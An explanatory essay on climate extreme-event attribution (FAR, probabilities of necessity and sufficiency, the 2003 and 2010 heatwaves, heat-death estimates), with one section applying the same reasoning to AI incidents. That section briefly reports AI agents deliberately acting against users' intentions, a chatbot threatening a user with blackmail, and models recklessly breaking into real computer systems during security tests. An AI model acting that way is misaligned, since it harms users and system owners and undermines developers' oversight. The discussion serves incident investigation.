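# Extreme event attribution, and whether AI incidents can be attributed to misalignment in the same way

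## What it means to attribute one event to a long-term cause

Extreme event attribution is a branch of climate science that estimates how far climate change altered the likelihood or severity of a particular heatwave, flood, drought or storm. The field began in the early 2000s and has since produced hundreds of published studies. *The evolving science of 'extreme weather attribution'* (Tandon, 2024) reports that climate change had made about three-quarters of the extremes in those studies more intense or more likely. Many of the best-known results come from World Weather Attribution, a research group founded in 2015 that publishes within days or weeks of an event. All of this work compares the world as it is with an estimate of the world as it would have been without climate change. Investigators of AI incidents have recently started making similar comparisons when an AI system did harm and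 the reason was in dispute.

### Trends and single events

For years, climate scientists said that nobody could attribute an individual event, such as a heatwave, to climate change. They had good reason, since heatwaves happened before anyone burned coal on an industrial scale, weather is chaotic, and any one heatwave needs several conditions to coincide, such as a stalled area of high pressure over dry soil.

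A trend is easier to attribute than a single event. Researchers compare a change observed over decades, usually in global mean temperature, with two sets of climate model simulations. One set includes only natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun, and the other adds human ones such as greenhouse gases. In the graphs of the Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025), the two simulated curves and the observed one lie close together until about 1930. After that, the observations follow the curve that includes human influence and diverge from the natural one. As Tandon recounts, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote in 1990 that it could not yet attribute most of the observed warming to greenhouse gases. By 2001 it reported consistent evidence of a human signal.

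People are harmed by particular floods and hot spells, not directly by a trend in the global mean. *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate* (Allen, Pall and colleagues, 2007), written for lawyers, therefore argues that attributing the trend is not enough in almost any real case of damage. The article also shows how muddled the language had become. All eight contributors said they would endorse both the statement that human influence had played a substantial role in causing the European heatwave of 2003 and the statement that attributing any single weather event to human influence is impossible in principle. These statements are compatible only if "cause" in the first means "add to the risk of" and "attribute" in the second means "show that the event would not have happened otherwise".

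Researchers got around this problem by asking how climate change had altered the risk of an event, an approach that goes back to Allen's *Liability for climate change* (2003). The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still said that individual extremes "cannot be attributed to external influences", but added that a change in their probability might be. Researchers can also ask about intensity, meaning how much hotter or wetter the event was than it would have been without warming. One study that Tandon cites found that climate change made the summer 2019 heatwave in France 1.5 to 3°C hotter and about 100 times more likely.

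### Probability ratio, attributable risk and return period

The counterfactual world is the world without the cause. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from climate models run without human emissions or from older measurements. They then need P1, the probability of the event in the world as it is, and P0, its probability in the counterfactual world.

In an invented town, the hottest day of the year reaches 38°C in one year out of 100 in the counterfactual world, so P0 is 0.01. In today's climate, it does so in one year out of 25, so P1 is 0.04. Three measures follow from these two probabilities.

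- The probability ratio, PR = P1/P0, is 0.04/0.01 = 4. The event has become four times likelier.
- The fraction of attributable risk, FAR = 1 − P0/P1, is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. Three-quarters of the event's present probability is due to the cause.
- The return period, 1/P, is the average time between events at least this extreme. It has fallen from 100 years to 25.

PR and FAR contain the same information, since FAR = 1 − 1/PR, but FAR changes little once PR is large. Raising PR from 10 to 100 raises FAR only from 0.9 to 0.99.

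An event that has become four times as likely can still be rare. In any given year, the town has a 96% chance of avoiding such a day. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one is about 64%, compared with 22% in the counterfactual world, so a 25-year return period does not guarantee one every 25 years. Headlines tend to report the ratio without saying how rare the event still is. When the United Kingdom first passed 40°C in July 2022, World Weather Attribution estimated the return period of that day's maximum at 1,000 years in the climate of 2022, which already included the warming.

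Real estimates are less tidy than the town's. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the hottest day of the year at Heathrow airport passed 35°C in one year between 1960 and 1991 and in six years between 1992 and 2024, a nearly sixfold rise. The Society also fitted an extreme value distribution, a type of probability curve for maxima such as each year's hottest day, and let it shift with global temperature. The estimated probability of passing 35°C rose ninefold, from 4.5% in 1975 to 41.5% in 2025. The two calculations compare slightly different things, since only the first uses multi-year periods, and attributing either rise to human influence assumes that nothing else changed at Heathrow. A single event in the early period is also very little data for estimating a rise.

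Climate models also provide too little data on rare events. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, put the usual number of simulations at 10 to 100 for each world. That is far too few to estimate the probability of a once-in-a-thousand-years event by counting how often it occurs, so researchers fit a curve to the results they have and estimate the probability from its tail.

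The answer also depends on the event definition, which is the choice of region, duration, variable and threshold. There is no single correct choice. *Frontiers in attributing climate extremes and associated impacts*, a 2024 review, says that defining the event is often the slowest step in a study and that the outcome depends strongly on it.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A FAR of 0.75 invites a bolder reading: that there is a 75% chance this heatwave would not have happened without climate change. Hannart and colleagues worked out when that reading is legitimate. One of them, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, had already split causation into two probabilities:

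- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both did in fact occur.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the event would have happened with the cause present, given that neither in fact occurred.

We can calculate both for the invented town by imagining 1,000 years of its weather, each played out twice, once with warming and once without, but otherwise identical. A 38°C day occurs in 40 of the years with warming and 10 of the years without it. If warming never prevents a hot day that would have occurred anyway, all 10 of those years are among the 40. The other 30 would not have reached 38°C without warming, so PN is 30/40, or 0.75, exactly the FAR. Of the 990 years that stay below 38°C without warming, 30 reach it with warming, so PS is 30/990, or about 0.03. In general, PS = 1 − (1 − P1)/(1 − P0).

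FAR equals PN only under two conditions. The first is monotonicity, the assumption above that the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have occurred. The second is exogeneity, which means that nothing else drives both the cause and the event. A falling barometer does not meet this second condition as a cause of rain, because low pressure causes both. Rain reliably follows a falling barometer, but holding the needle still would not prevent it. Greenhouse gases do meet the condition in a climate model, because the modeller prescribes them.

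Monotonicity is easy to accept for heat but harder for storms, because a warmer atmosphere might steer a storm away from a town it would otherwise have struck. If exogeneity holds and monotonicity fails, FAR becomes a lower bound on PN. Suppose only 5 of the town's 10 unwarmed hot years were also hot in the warmed run. Then 35 of the 40 hot years in the warmed run would not have been hot without warming, so PN is 0.875 while FAR is still 0.75.

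A cause can be nearly necessary for an event without being close to sufficient. Hannart and colleagues illustrate this with an example from law, in which someone fires a gun in an apparently deserted public place and hits a stranger a kilometre away. Without the shot the stranger would be unhurt, so PN is close to one. But such a shot almost never hits anybody, so PS is close to zero. A court is concerned with PN. In a civil case the threshold is one half, which corresponds to a PR of 2 under the two conditions. A planner who wants to know what continued emissions will bring also needs PS.

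Extreme weather mostly resembles the gunshot. For the European heatwave of 2003, the same authors chose illustrative values that gave a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072. Hannart (2019), in *Climate change and causal attribution*, reports a PN of about 0.8 and a PS of about 0.07 for the fire weather behind the 2016 wildfire at Fort McMurray in Canada. PS is low because these events are rare even when the cause is present, so they must also need other conditions that the cause cannot supply.

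Widen the event definition and the balance shifts. "A 38°C day this year" and "at least one 38°C day in the next 25 years" are different events, and the town's figures come out very differently if each climate stays fixed throughout:

| Event: at least one 38°C day in | P0 | P1 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 100 years | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

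Over a century, warming makes such a day almost certain, but the day would probably have come at some point anyway. Long-term trends are the rare case where PN and PS are both high. In one of Hannart's examples, the warming between 1951 and 2010 has a probability of 0.99 with human emissions and 0.01 without them, so PN and PS are both 0.99. This is a large part of why "humans caused global warming" is so much easier to defend than "humans caused this flood".

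The distinction also answers an objection from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who argued in 2012 that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can assert that carbon dioxide caused one. Hannart and colleagues reply that this requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, a standard that hardly anything meets. They also argue that the cautious formula "climate change did not cause the event, it only raised the odds" is often too weak and sometimes wrong. They have a point, but we still cannot tell from a PN of 0.75 whether this year's hot day was one of the 30 that would not have happened without warming or one of the 10 that would have happened anyway.

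However, necessity alone is too broad a test. Every wildfire needs oxygen, but investigators don't name oxygen as the cause. Hannart therefore also requires a cause to be atypical, meaning that people would not simply take it for granted in the circumstances. An electrical fault meets this requirement, but he calls it "debatable" whether greenhouse gas emissions do for a single wildfire.

### The same question about an AI system

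When an AI system does harm, people ask whether misalignment was the cause. Roughly, a misaligned system acts on aims or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend. There are usually other possible explanations. The task may have been confusing, or the people running the system may have set it up badly, such as by leaving open a connection they believed was closed. The system may also have made a mistake, which here means that it caused harm without realising it, through confusion or lack of ability.

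Whether an incident can be attributed to misalignment depends on how strictly the term is defined. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrow definition, under which a system is misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm" that its developers did not want. If a system tells a harmful joke about death to a user at a funeral, the paper counts this as a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral. However, "knowing" is broad here and covers any reason for the harm that is present in the system or its training, even if the system never reasons about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the strict sense more plainly in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

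The broad definition does not require knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a system as misaligned if it has a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. An early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail counts as misaligned because no one intended such output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also used the word broadly in September 2026, when it discussed incidents it had disclosed that July. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it classed both recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence as misalignment.

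The same event can count as misalignment under one definition and not under the other. A system that continues a task after convincing itself, on poor evidence, that nobody can get hurt is misaligned in the broad sense. Whether it is misaligned in the strict sense depends on what it knew, which is much harder to establish.

Neither definition lets investigators judge whether a system is misaligned from the damage alone, because an aligned system can do damage by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that unless investigators establish the relevant intention independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) makes a related case for "model forensics", which means investigating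 why a model took a bad action. The post notes that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

Misalignment and a faulty set-up can both be necessary for the same incident, so asking which one caused it may be the wrong question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the July incidents on both a failure of operational security and the models' dispositions. To say how necessary the disposition was, an investigator needs P0, which here is how often the harm would have occurred without that disposition, given the same task, permissions and fault in the set-up. A climate modeller can leave the greenhouse gases out of a simulation, but recklessness is not a separate input that can be left out of an AI model, so investigators more often change what the model sees and run it again.

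## The European heatwave of 2003: the first attribution, and the step from weather to deaths

Event attribution began in 2003, when Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, opened an article by asking whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. A claimant would have to connect emissions to a particular flood or heatwave, which most climate scientists then thought was impossible.

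Allen borrowed a solution from epidemiology. A doctor usually cannot tell whether smoking caused one patient's cancer, because non-smokers get cancer too. But if smokers get a disease ten times as often as otherwise similar non-smokers, smoking added nine in ten of the smokers' cases, a share epidemiologists call the attributable fraction. Allen applied the same calculation to weather. If past emissions have made a flood ten times more likely and the flood happens, he wrote, we can attribute "90 percent of any damage" to those emissions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather* quotes the passage to attack it.

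The comparison with smoking is imperfect in two ways. Epidemiologists can count cases among people who never smoked, whereas nobody can observe an Earth without emissions. And a patient either has the disease or does not, so the share of cases caused by smoking is also the share of harm it caused. Heatwaves vary in intensity, and a slightly weaker one still kills people. Climate models offered a way to deal with the first problem within two years of the heatwave, but the second took much longer to resolve.

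### How Stott, Stone and Allen did it

The summer of 2003 was probably Europe's hottest since at least 1500. According to the IPCC, average temperatures reached up to five standard deviations above the long-term mean. If summer temperatures followed a bell curve, a five-standard-deviation summer would occur about once in 3.5 million years, so the bell curve is probably a poor fit.

In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) asked how much human influence had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They called it "ill-posed" to ask whether human influence had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such event might have occurred by chance.

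They first defined the event as the average temperature from June to August over a large block of southern Europe and the Mediterranean. Averages like this fluctuate less than one city's weather, and climate models simulate them better. But an event defined this way is fairly different from the August heat in Paris that killed people.

They then set the threshold at 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. The summer of 2003, at about 2.3°C above average, was the only one to pass it since the instrumental record began in 1851. Their result therefore applies to all summers more than 1.6°C above average, including many milder than 2003.

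They then used climate model simulations of the twentieth century, some with natural influences alone and some with human ones as well. A model can respond too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, so they scaled its warming to fit the observations. For example, if a model warmed the region by 1°C but the measurements fitted best with 0.8°C, the human contribution would be multiplied by 0.8. Natural variability makes the fit uncertain, so several multipliers are plausible. Each gives its own P1 and P0 once the model's year-to-year variations are added back.

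From this spread of answers they concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a best estimate of a factor of 4 (range 2 to 10), which makes the FAR 0.75 (range 0.5 to 0.9).

In Grist's *Study says human activity raises risk of heat waves; lawsuits possible*, climatologists Christoph Schär and Gerd Jendritzky called the study the first successful attempt of its kind. Schär also told HealthDay that applying the model to such an extreme event involved many uncertainties and that others would need to corroborate the result. The model's variability is one weak point. If its summers vary less than real ones, the counterfactual world produces too few hot summers by chance, which makes P0 too low and the ratio too high.

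### Why a doubling mattered to lawyers

A doubled risk puts FAR at one half, the usual threshold in a civil case. In *The blame game* (2004), published alongside the heatwave study, Allen and Richard Lord, a senior British lawyer, asked who would pay for the damage. Allen said the human share of the risk was "starting to reach the level where a court might find the emitters responsible" (Resilience, *Climate change culprits could face court*, 2004). He also thought there might be few defendants, because a substantial fraction of the extra carbon dioxide could be traced to the products of a few dozen companies.

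Under a rule that requires the probability to have doubled, a claimant gets nothing at a probability ratio of 1.9 and everything at 2.1. According to the New Statesman, Allen's 2003 article had proposed a smoother alternative, which he called a "mean likelihood-weighted liability". It would average the liability over all the possibilities consistent with the evidence. The claimant would then recover about 47% of the damage at a ratio of 1.9 and about 52% at 2.1.

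The 2004 study was about the average temperature of a summer. It did not link that temperature to a death, which is the damage a claimant would be suing over.

### From degrees to deaths

Heat strains the heart and kidneys and worsens existing illness, so when it kills someone, doctors rarely record it as the primary cause. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes two main ways to address this problem.

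Public health agencies often count excess deaths, meaning all deaths in a period minus the usual number. In the week of 22–28 June 2026, Germany recorded 23,932 deaths against an average of 18,179 for that week in 2022–25, an excess of 5,753. The method is quick, but it cannot separate heat from other causes of death, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization first put Germany's excess deaths over two years at 195,000, but eventually cut the figure to 102,000 after statisticians objected to its assumptions. Excess deaths alone also cannot show what climate change contributed, because there are no death records from a world without it.

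The other method can do this by fitting an exposure-response curve, which gives the death rate at each temperature. Researchers fit the curve to years of daily temperatures and deaths for one place, after removing seasonal patterns and long-term trends. They allow for deaths that follow a hot day by days or weeks. The curve is usually U-shaped. In France, mortality is lowest when the day's maximum is about 20°C and rises on either side.

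If a temperature multiplies the death rate by R, then heat accounts for a fraction 1 − 1/R of that day's deaths. To find the part due to climate change, researchers subtract the warming from the observed temperature, use the same curve of death rate against temperature to recalculate the heat deaths at the cooler value, and take the difference between the two results.

Suppose the invented town of the previous section is a big city where 100 people die on a mild summer day, and that warming has made its hot days 2°C hotter. With an invented but plausible curve, and ignoring delayed deaths, the sums look like this:

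| Day's maximum | Heat deaths | Heat deaths if 2°C cooler | Due to warming | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| 38°C | 40 | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| 40°C | 56 | 40 | 16 | 29% |

On hotter days, the extra two degrees kill more people but account for a smaller share of the deaths. Without them, a 40°C day would still have reached 38°C, which is also deadly.

Researchers first attributed heatwave deaths in two steps, first climate and then mortality, in 2016, thirteen years after the 2003 heatwave. According to Carbon Brief, their study covered Paris and London in the summer of 2003 and attributed 506 of 735 deaths in Paris (69%) to human influence, but only 64 of 315 in London (20%).

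By 2025, the same kind of estimate took days. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine covered 12 cities in the heatwave of 23 June to 2 July 2025, in what PreventionWeb's *Climate change tripled heat-related deaths in early summer European heatwave* calls the first rapid study of its kind. They followed it with *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025). The next year, Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves*, studied England and Wales, and Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, returned to the 854 cities. Their estimates, with 95% intervals where available, are:

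| Period and place | Heat deaths | Due to climate change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June–2 July 2025, 12 cities | 2,300 | 1,500 | 65% |
| Summer 2025, 854 cities | 24,400 | 16,469 (15,013–17,864) | 68% |
| 21–29 May 2026, England and Wales | 553 (426–704) | 327 (191–461) | 59% (36–75%) |
| 18–28 June 2026, England and Wales | 2,183 (1,582–2,724) | 825 (441–1,230) | 38% (22–53%) |
| June–August 2026, 854 cities | 50,391 (46,026–53,878) | 32,619 (26,078–38,237) | 65% (53–73%) |

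The same kind of modelling gives about 28,000 heat deaths for the summer of 2003, according to *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026).

The shares follow the same pattern as in the invented city. England's June heatwave was far more extreme than its May one, and climate change accounts for a smaller share of the deaths. In the 854-city study, the highest shares, about 80%, are in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland. Summers there were fairly cool and would barely have reached dangerous temperatures without warming, so most of the few heat deaths would not have happened without it.

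### How far to trust the death estimates

The British estimate was soon tested. The team put the toll for the whole United Kingdom in May and June 2026 at about 2,700. A blog post by Oxford academics objected that the provisional national death figures did not reflect this toll, and that "modelling tells us nothing". At the end of July the UK Health Security Agency published its own figure of 2,877, based on observed deaths. Antonio Gasparrini, one of the modellers, called the two figures "spectacularly close".

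The totals are close, but the figures for May match less well. The agency counted 753 deaths in England in four days of May, while the modellers had estimated 553 for England and Wales over nine days, with an upper limit of 704. For June the figures were 2,124 and 2,183 respectively. People's bodies have not yet adjusted to heat when a heatwave comes early, and a curve fitted mostly to later heat might miss some of the resulting deaths, though a single comparison is not enough to show this.

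More importantly, this tested the number of heat deaths, not the share due to climate change. No agency can count the people who would have died in a cooler June. Researchers attribute fewer deaths to climate change if they subtract fewer degrees, and estimates of how many to subtract differ. For the two British heatwaves, the observational records implied that peak temperatures would have been about 3–4°C lower without human-caused warming, but the climate model gave a difference of only about 1.5–1.7°C. Barnes and colleagues considered the model figure conservative, partly because the simulations end before 2026. The later 854-city paper also warns that its proportions are probably sensitive to the attribution model.

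The curves for the 854 cities are based on deaths between 2000 and 2019 in more than 230 cities, and the researchers used age, location and social conditions to extend them to the rest. As the Urban Journalism Network's *The most dangerously hot summer that Europe has experienced* (2026) points out, the curves cannot reflect recent protective measures, so they may overstate deaths in cities that have prepared well. Using the same curve with and without warming also assumes that people would cope with heat equally well in either climate. In a Europe that had never warmed, people would probably be less used to 35°C, and more of them might die of it.

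### Why the share of risk is not the share of deaths

The Paris and London study followed Allen's suggestion about floods and used FAR to calculate the share of deaths attributable to climate change. It did not simply lower the heatwave's temperatures and recalculate the deaths from the curve relating temperature to mortality. Other researchers used FAR in the same way to divide up the cost of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

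Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events*, argue that this is generally a mistake. Their objection carries some weight because one co-author, Dann Mitchell, led the Paris and London study, and another, Dáithí Stone, had worked on the original 2003 attribution with Allen. In 2005 Stone and Allen had described a FAR of 0.9 as meaning that 90% of the events in a class were attributable. That describes how often such events happen and does not divide up the damage from any one of them.

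In the invented city, the hottest day reaches 38°C four times as often as it would without warming, so FAR is 0.75. A 38°C day kills 40 people, and multiplying that by FAR gives 30 deaths due to climate change, but the table gave 14. The multiplication is wrong because it counts no deaths on days below 38°C. Without warming, the city would have stayed under 38°C in three-quarters of cases, but it might still have reached 36°C, which kills 26 people.

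Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues recommend holding the rarity of the event fixed and comparing its size in the two worlds. In their example, today's once-in-50-years heatwave kills 200 people and the counterfactual world's once-in-50-years heatwave kills 100, so climate change is responsible for 100 deaths. In the invented city, where warming adds 2°C to every hot day, this method gives the same answer as cooling the day and reading the curve again.

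They also tried both calculations on real events. On 26 July 2006, heat killed about 60 people in London. FAR for a day at least that deadly was between 0.37 and 0.50, which would assign 22 to 30 of the deaths to climate change. But a toll of 60 comes about once in four years in the present climate, and without human influence the once-in-four-years toll would be 50. The difference is 10 deaths (range 1 to 19), or 17% of the toll. For landslip and other claims paid by New Zealand's public insurer after heavy rain in April 2017, FAR was 0.16 to 0.41, but only 7% of the NZ$7.39 million paid was attributable to climate change.

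The gap can be larger still. In the climate model, heat like that of June 2026 in England and Wales had become 5.7 times more likely, a FAR of about 0.82. Multiplying the 2,183 deaths by that FAR gives roughly 1,800, more than twice the direct estimate of 825 and well above its upper limit. From the May heatwave to the June one, FAR rises from 0.68 to 0.82, while the attributable share of deaths falls from 59% to 38%. FAR also changes with the definition of the event, although the deaths stay the same. The FARs above are for such heat at any time of year. Defining the event as such heat in June raises the probability ratio to 15.7 and FAR to 0.94.

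FAR is still the right measure when damage is all or nothing, but most damage is not. If the city's power grid failed at 38°C and worked perfectly at 37.9°C, three-quarters of its blackouts, and of the damage they did, would be due to warming. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the example of a death toll high enough to overwhelm the health service.

This complicates the legal argument that made a doubling of risk seem so important. Climate change much more than doubled the risk of the June 2026 heatwave. But if a family sued over one death in it, and nothing more were known about the victim, the chance that this person would have lived without climate change would be about 38%, less than one half.

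## The Russian heatwave of 2010: two studies with opposite headlines

Climate change can affect the size of an event and its probability to very different degrees. In 2011 this difference led to a public dispute over the 2010 heatwave in Russia.

In July 2010 an area of high pressure stalled over western Russia. The air beneath it sank and warmed, few clouds formed, and the region had its hottest July since at least 1880. The heat killed tens of thousands of people and ruined much of the grain harvest. News reports disagreed about whether climate change was to blame. The Moscow Times published *Last Summer's Heat Wave Was 'Natural'* (2011) in March, and Mongabay published *Killer Russian heatwave product of climate change* (2011) in October. Each headline followed a peer-reviewed study.

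### The case for a natural cause

Randall Dole of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues looked for slowly changing influences that might have given warning of the heatwave, such as greenhouse gases, ocean temperatures and sea ice (Dole, Hoerling and colleagues, 2011, *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*).

They started with the temperature record for a box of roughly 1,100 by 1,300 km around Moscow. The linear trend in July temperatures from 1880 to 2009 was a fall of 0.1°C over the period, and the ten hottest Julys were spread across it. They reasoned that if the region had not warmed, warming was very unlikely to have added much to the heat.

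They then ran two models of the atmosphere 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and 50 times each with average conditions for 1971–2000. If the 2010 conditions had caused the heatwave, it should have shown up in the average of the runs, but the average response was weak and had the wrong pattern. Some individual runs did produce a similar stalled high-pressure system and similar heat, which suggested that chance alone could produce such a heatwave.

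Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural and that greenhouse warming was very unlikely to have contributed substantially to its magnitude. They also acknowledged, though not in the headline, that fifty runs were too few to assess changes in rare extremes and that the region might be "on the cusp" of a rapid rise in the probability of such heat. Because their comparison used the climate of 1971–2000, which had already warmed somewhat, the model experiment could not detect the effect of earlier warming.

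### The case for warming

In *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) asked how many heat records to expect in a place where the climate is warming. For Moscow, they used July temperatures from a single weather station.

In a climate without a trend, the 100th year of measurements has a 1 in 100 chance of being the hottest so far, and the 130th year has a 1 in 130 chance. The last ten years of a 130-year series should then contain about 0.08 records on average. To estimate the expected number of records with warming, Rahmstorf and Coumou drew a smooth curve through the Moscow data to represent the slow change in climate, added random year-to-year variations of the right size, and repeated this 100,000 times. They left out July 2010 so that the heatwave would not inflate the estimated trend.

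The Potsdam Institute's *The Moscow heat wave of summer 2010* puts the probability that the heat record would not have occurred without warming at about 80%. The simulations produced an average of 0.41 records in the decade 2000–2009 with the warming trend and 0.079 without it, and (0.41 − 0.079)/0.41 is 0.81.

The 80% is a FAR, which they read as a probability of necessity. It depends little on the years chosen. Skeptical Science's *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming* reports 78% for the data from 1910 to 2009, and 88% for 1911 to 2010, which includes the heatwave. "Warming" here means the smooth curve, whatever caused it. A "record" is any July hotter than all earlier ones, even by a tenth of a degree, so the 80% does not refer specifically to heat as extreme as that of 2010.

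### Had western Russia warmed at all?

The two teams also disagreed about how much July had warmed. Dole and colleagues found no warming, while Rahmstorf and Coumou found a lot. In a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou attributed the difference to an adjustment for urban heat. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so the compilers of one global data set automatically reduce the warming measured at city stations. For Moscow, they had subtracted 1.8°C from the warming in every calendar month, although the city's extra heat occurs mostly in winter. This turned a summer warming of about 1.7°C since 1880 into a slight cooling.

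The period mattered too, because most of the recent warming came after 1979. Satellites showed 1.4°C of July warming around Moscow between 1979 and 2009. The NOAA team replied in *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave*, a draft it put online in November 2011. All the team's data sets now showed warming since 1979, at 0.20 to 0.49°C per decade, but all showed less than the Moscow station, which the team considered a poor guide to the whole region. The team still thought it was premature to attribute the trend to humans, because the region had warmed about as fast over 30 years early in the twentieth century.

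The urban correction was clearly wrong for July, but a single station in a growing city is weak evidence for a claim about western Russia. By then NOAA accepted that warming could have raised the probability of exceeding a given temperature, but it warned that the size of the increase depended heavily on how much warming was assumed.

### How most of the heat can be natural and most of the risk man-made

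Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) argued in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that the two studies did not substantively contradict each other. Dole's team had asked how much of the heatwave's intensity was due to warming, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked how much more likely warming had made a heat record.

An invented region illustrates the difference. Its July temperature averages 18°C and follows a bell curve from year to year, with a standard deviation of 1.7°C, about the same as Moscow's. The region then warms by 1°C, and nothing else changes. A July of 23°C is 5°C above the old average. Warming accounts for one of those five degrees and weather for the other four. But a July at least that hot used to come once in about 610 years and now comes once in about 107, which makes it 5.7 times as likely.

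The probability rises so much because a bell curve falls away steeply at its edges. Before the warming, 23°C was 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and afterwards it is only 2.4. The same 1°C has a different effect at each threshold:

| July temperature | Return period before warming | Return period after warming | PR | FAR | Warming's share of the degrees above the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
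| 19°C | 3.6 years | 2 years | 1.8 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 21°C | 26 years | 8.4 years | 3.1 | 0.68 | 33% |
| 23°C | 610 years | 107 years | 5.7 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 25°C | 52,000 years | 4,800 years | 11 | 0.91 | 14% |

The more extreme a July is, the smaller the share of its heat that warming accounts for, but the larger the share of the risk of such a month occurring. Disputes like the one in 2011 are therefore most likely over the most extreme events, which are also the ones people most want explained.

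Otto and colleagues needed far more than 50 runs to test this on the real heatwave, so they used a climate model that volunteers ran on their home computers, with about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s and 1,200 of the 2000s. A heatwave like that of 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs, which gives a PR of 3 and a FAR of 0.67. The once-in-33-years heatwave was about 1°C hotter in the 2000s runs than in the 1960s runs, while July 2010 was more than 5°C above the 1960s average.

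They called these numbers illustrative, with good reason. The model's temperatures were 3°C too high, which they had to correct before counting heatwaves. In their separate estimate from observations, the return period fell by a similar ratio, from about 1,000 years to 250, but the heatwave was nearly eight times rarer than in the model. Greenhouse gases had also already risen by the 1960s, so that decade is not a counterfactual world without human emissions.

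The reconciliation works only if the region had warmed. If July temperatures had fallen slightly since 1880, as Dole and colleagues thought, a shift in the average could not have made the heatwave more likely. Otto and colleagues dealt with this by using only data from after 1950, which they considered more reliable, and found that the region had warmed about 1.9 times as fast as the globe (give or take 0.8). That margin matters a lot because, in the invented region, 0.5°C of warming makes a 23°C July 2.5 times more likely, while 1.5°C makes it 12 times more likely. "No substantive contradiction" therefore slightly overstates the agreement between the two papers, since they reached compatible conclusions from conflicting temperature trends.

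FARs for different causes can add up to more than one, because the same heatwave can need both warming and dry soil. The 80% for warming therefore does not limit natural causes to 20%. According to *GHWR, a multi-method global heatwave and warm-spell record and toolbox*, the dry soil in western Russia alone raised the odds of a severe heatwave sixfold, which corresponds to a FAR of about 0.83. Added to the 0.8 for warming, that makes 1.63.

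Carbon Brief describes a later study that combined the 80% figure with an estimate of more than 55,000 deaths and attributed almost 45,000 of them to human-caused climate change. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues criticised this kind of misuse of FAR. Multiplying the deaths by warming's share of the heat, perhaps a fifth, would not give the right number either, because deaths do not rise in proportion to temperature.

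### How area, duration and threshold change the result

The table shows how much the threshold matters. Hagan (2026), in *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable*, found the same pattern when he estimated the effect of soil moisture, rather than greenhouse gases, on the Russian heatwave. The ratio rose with the threshold to about ten, although he had to extrapolate his model to reach that value. He calls a ratio reported without its threshold "underspecified".

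Area and duration matter because averaging smooths out the weather but leaves the warming trend about the same. Suppose 1°C of warming acts on three different events, each of which used to happen once in 100 years:

- For the temperature of one particular July day at one station, with a standard deviation of 4°C, the PR is 1.9.
- For one city's July average, with a standard deviation of 1.7°C, it is 4.1.
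- For a continent's summer average, with a standard deviation of 1°C, it is 9.2.

These standard deviations are only illustrative, but the effect also appears in real heatwaves. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) notes that the European heatwave of 2003 has a higher PR when defined as a summer average over Europe than as the hottest ten days in the places where the heat did the most damage. The original study used the summer average, and Angélil and colleagues (2018) point out that about a third of the study area was in North Africa.

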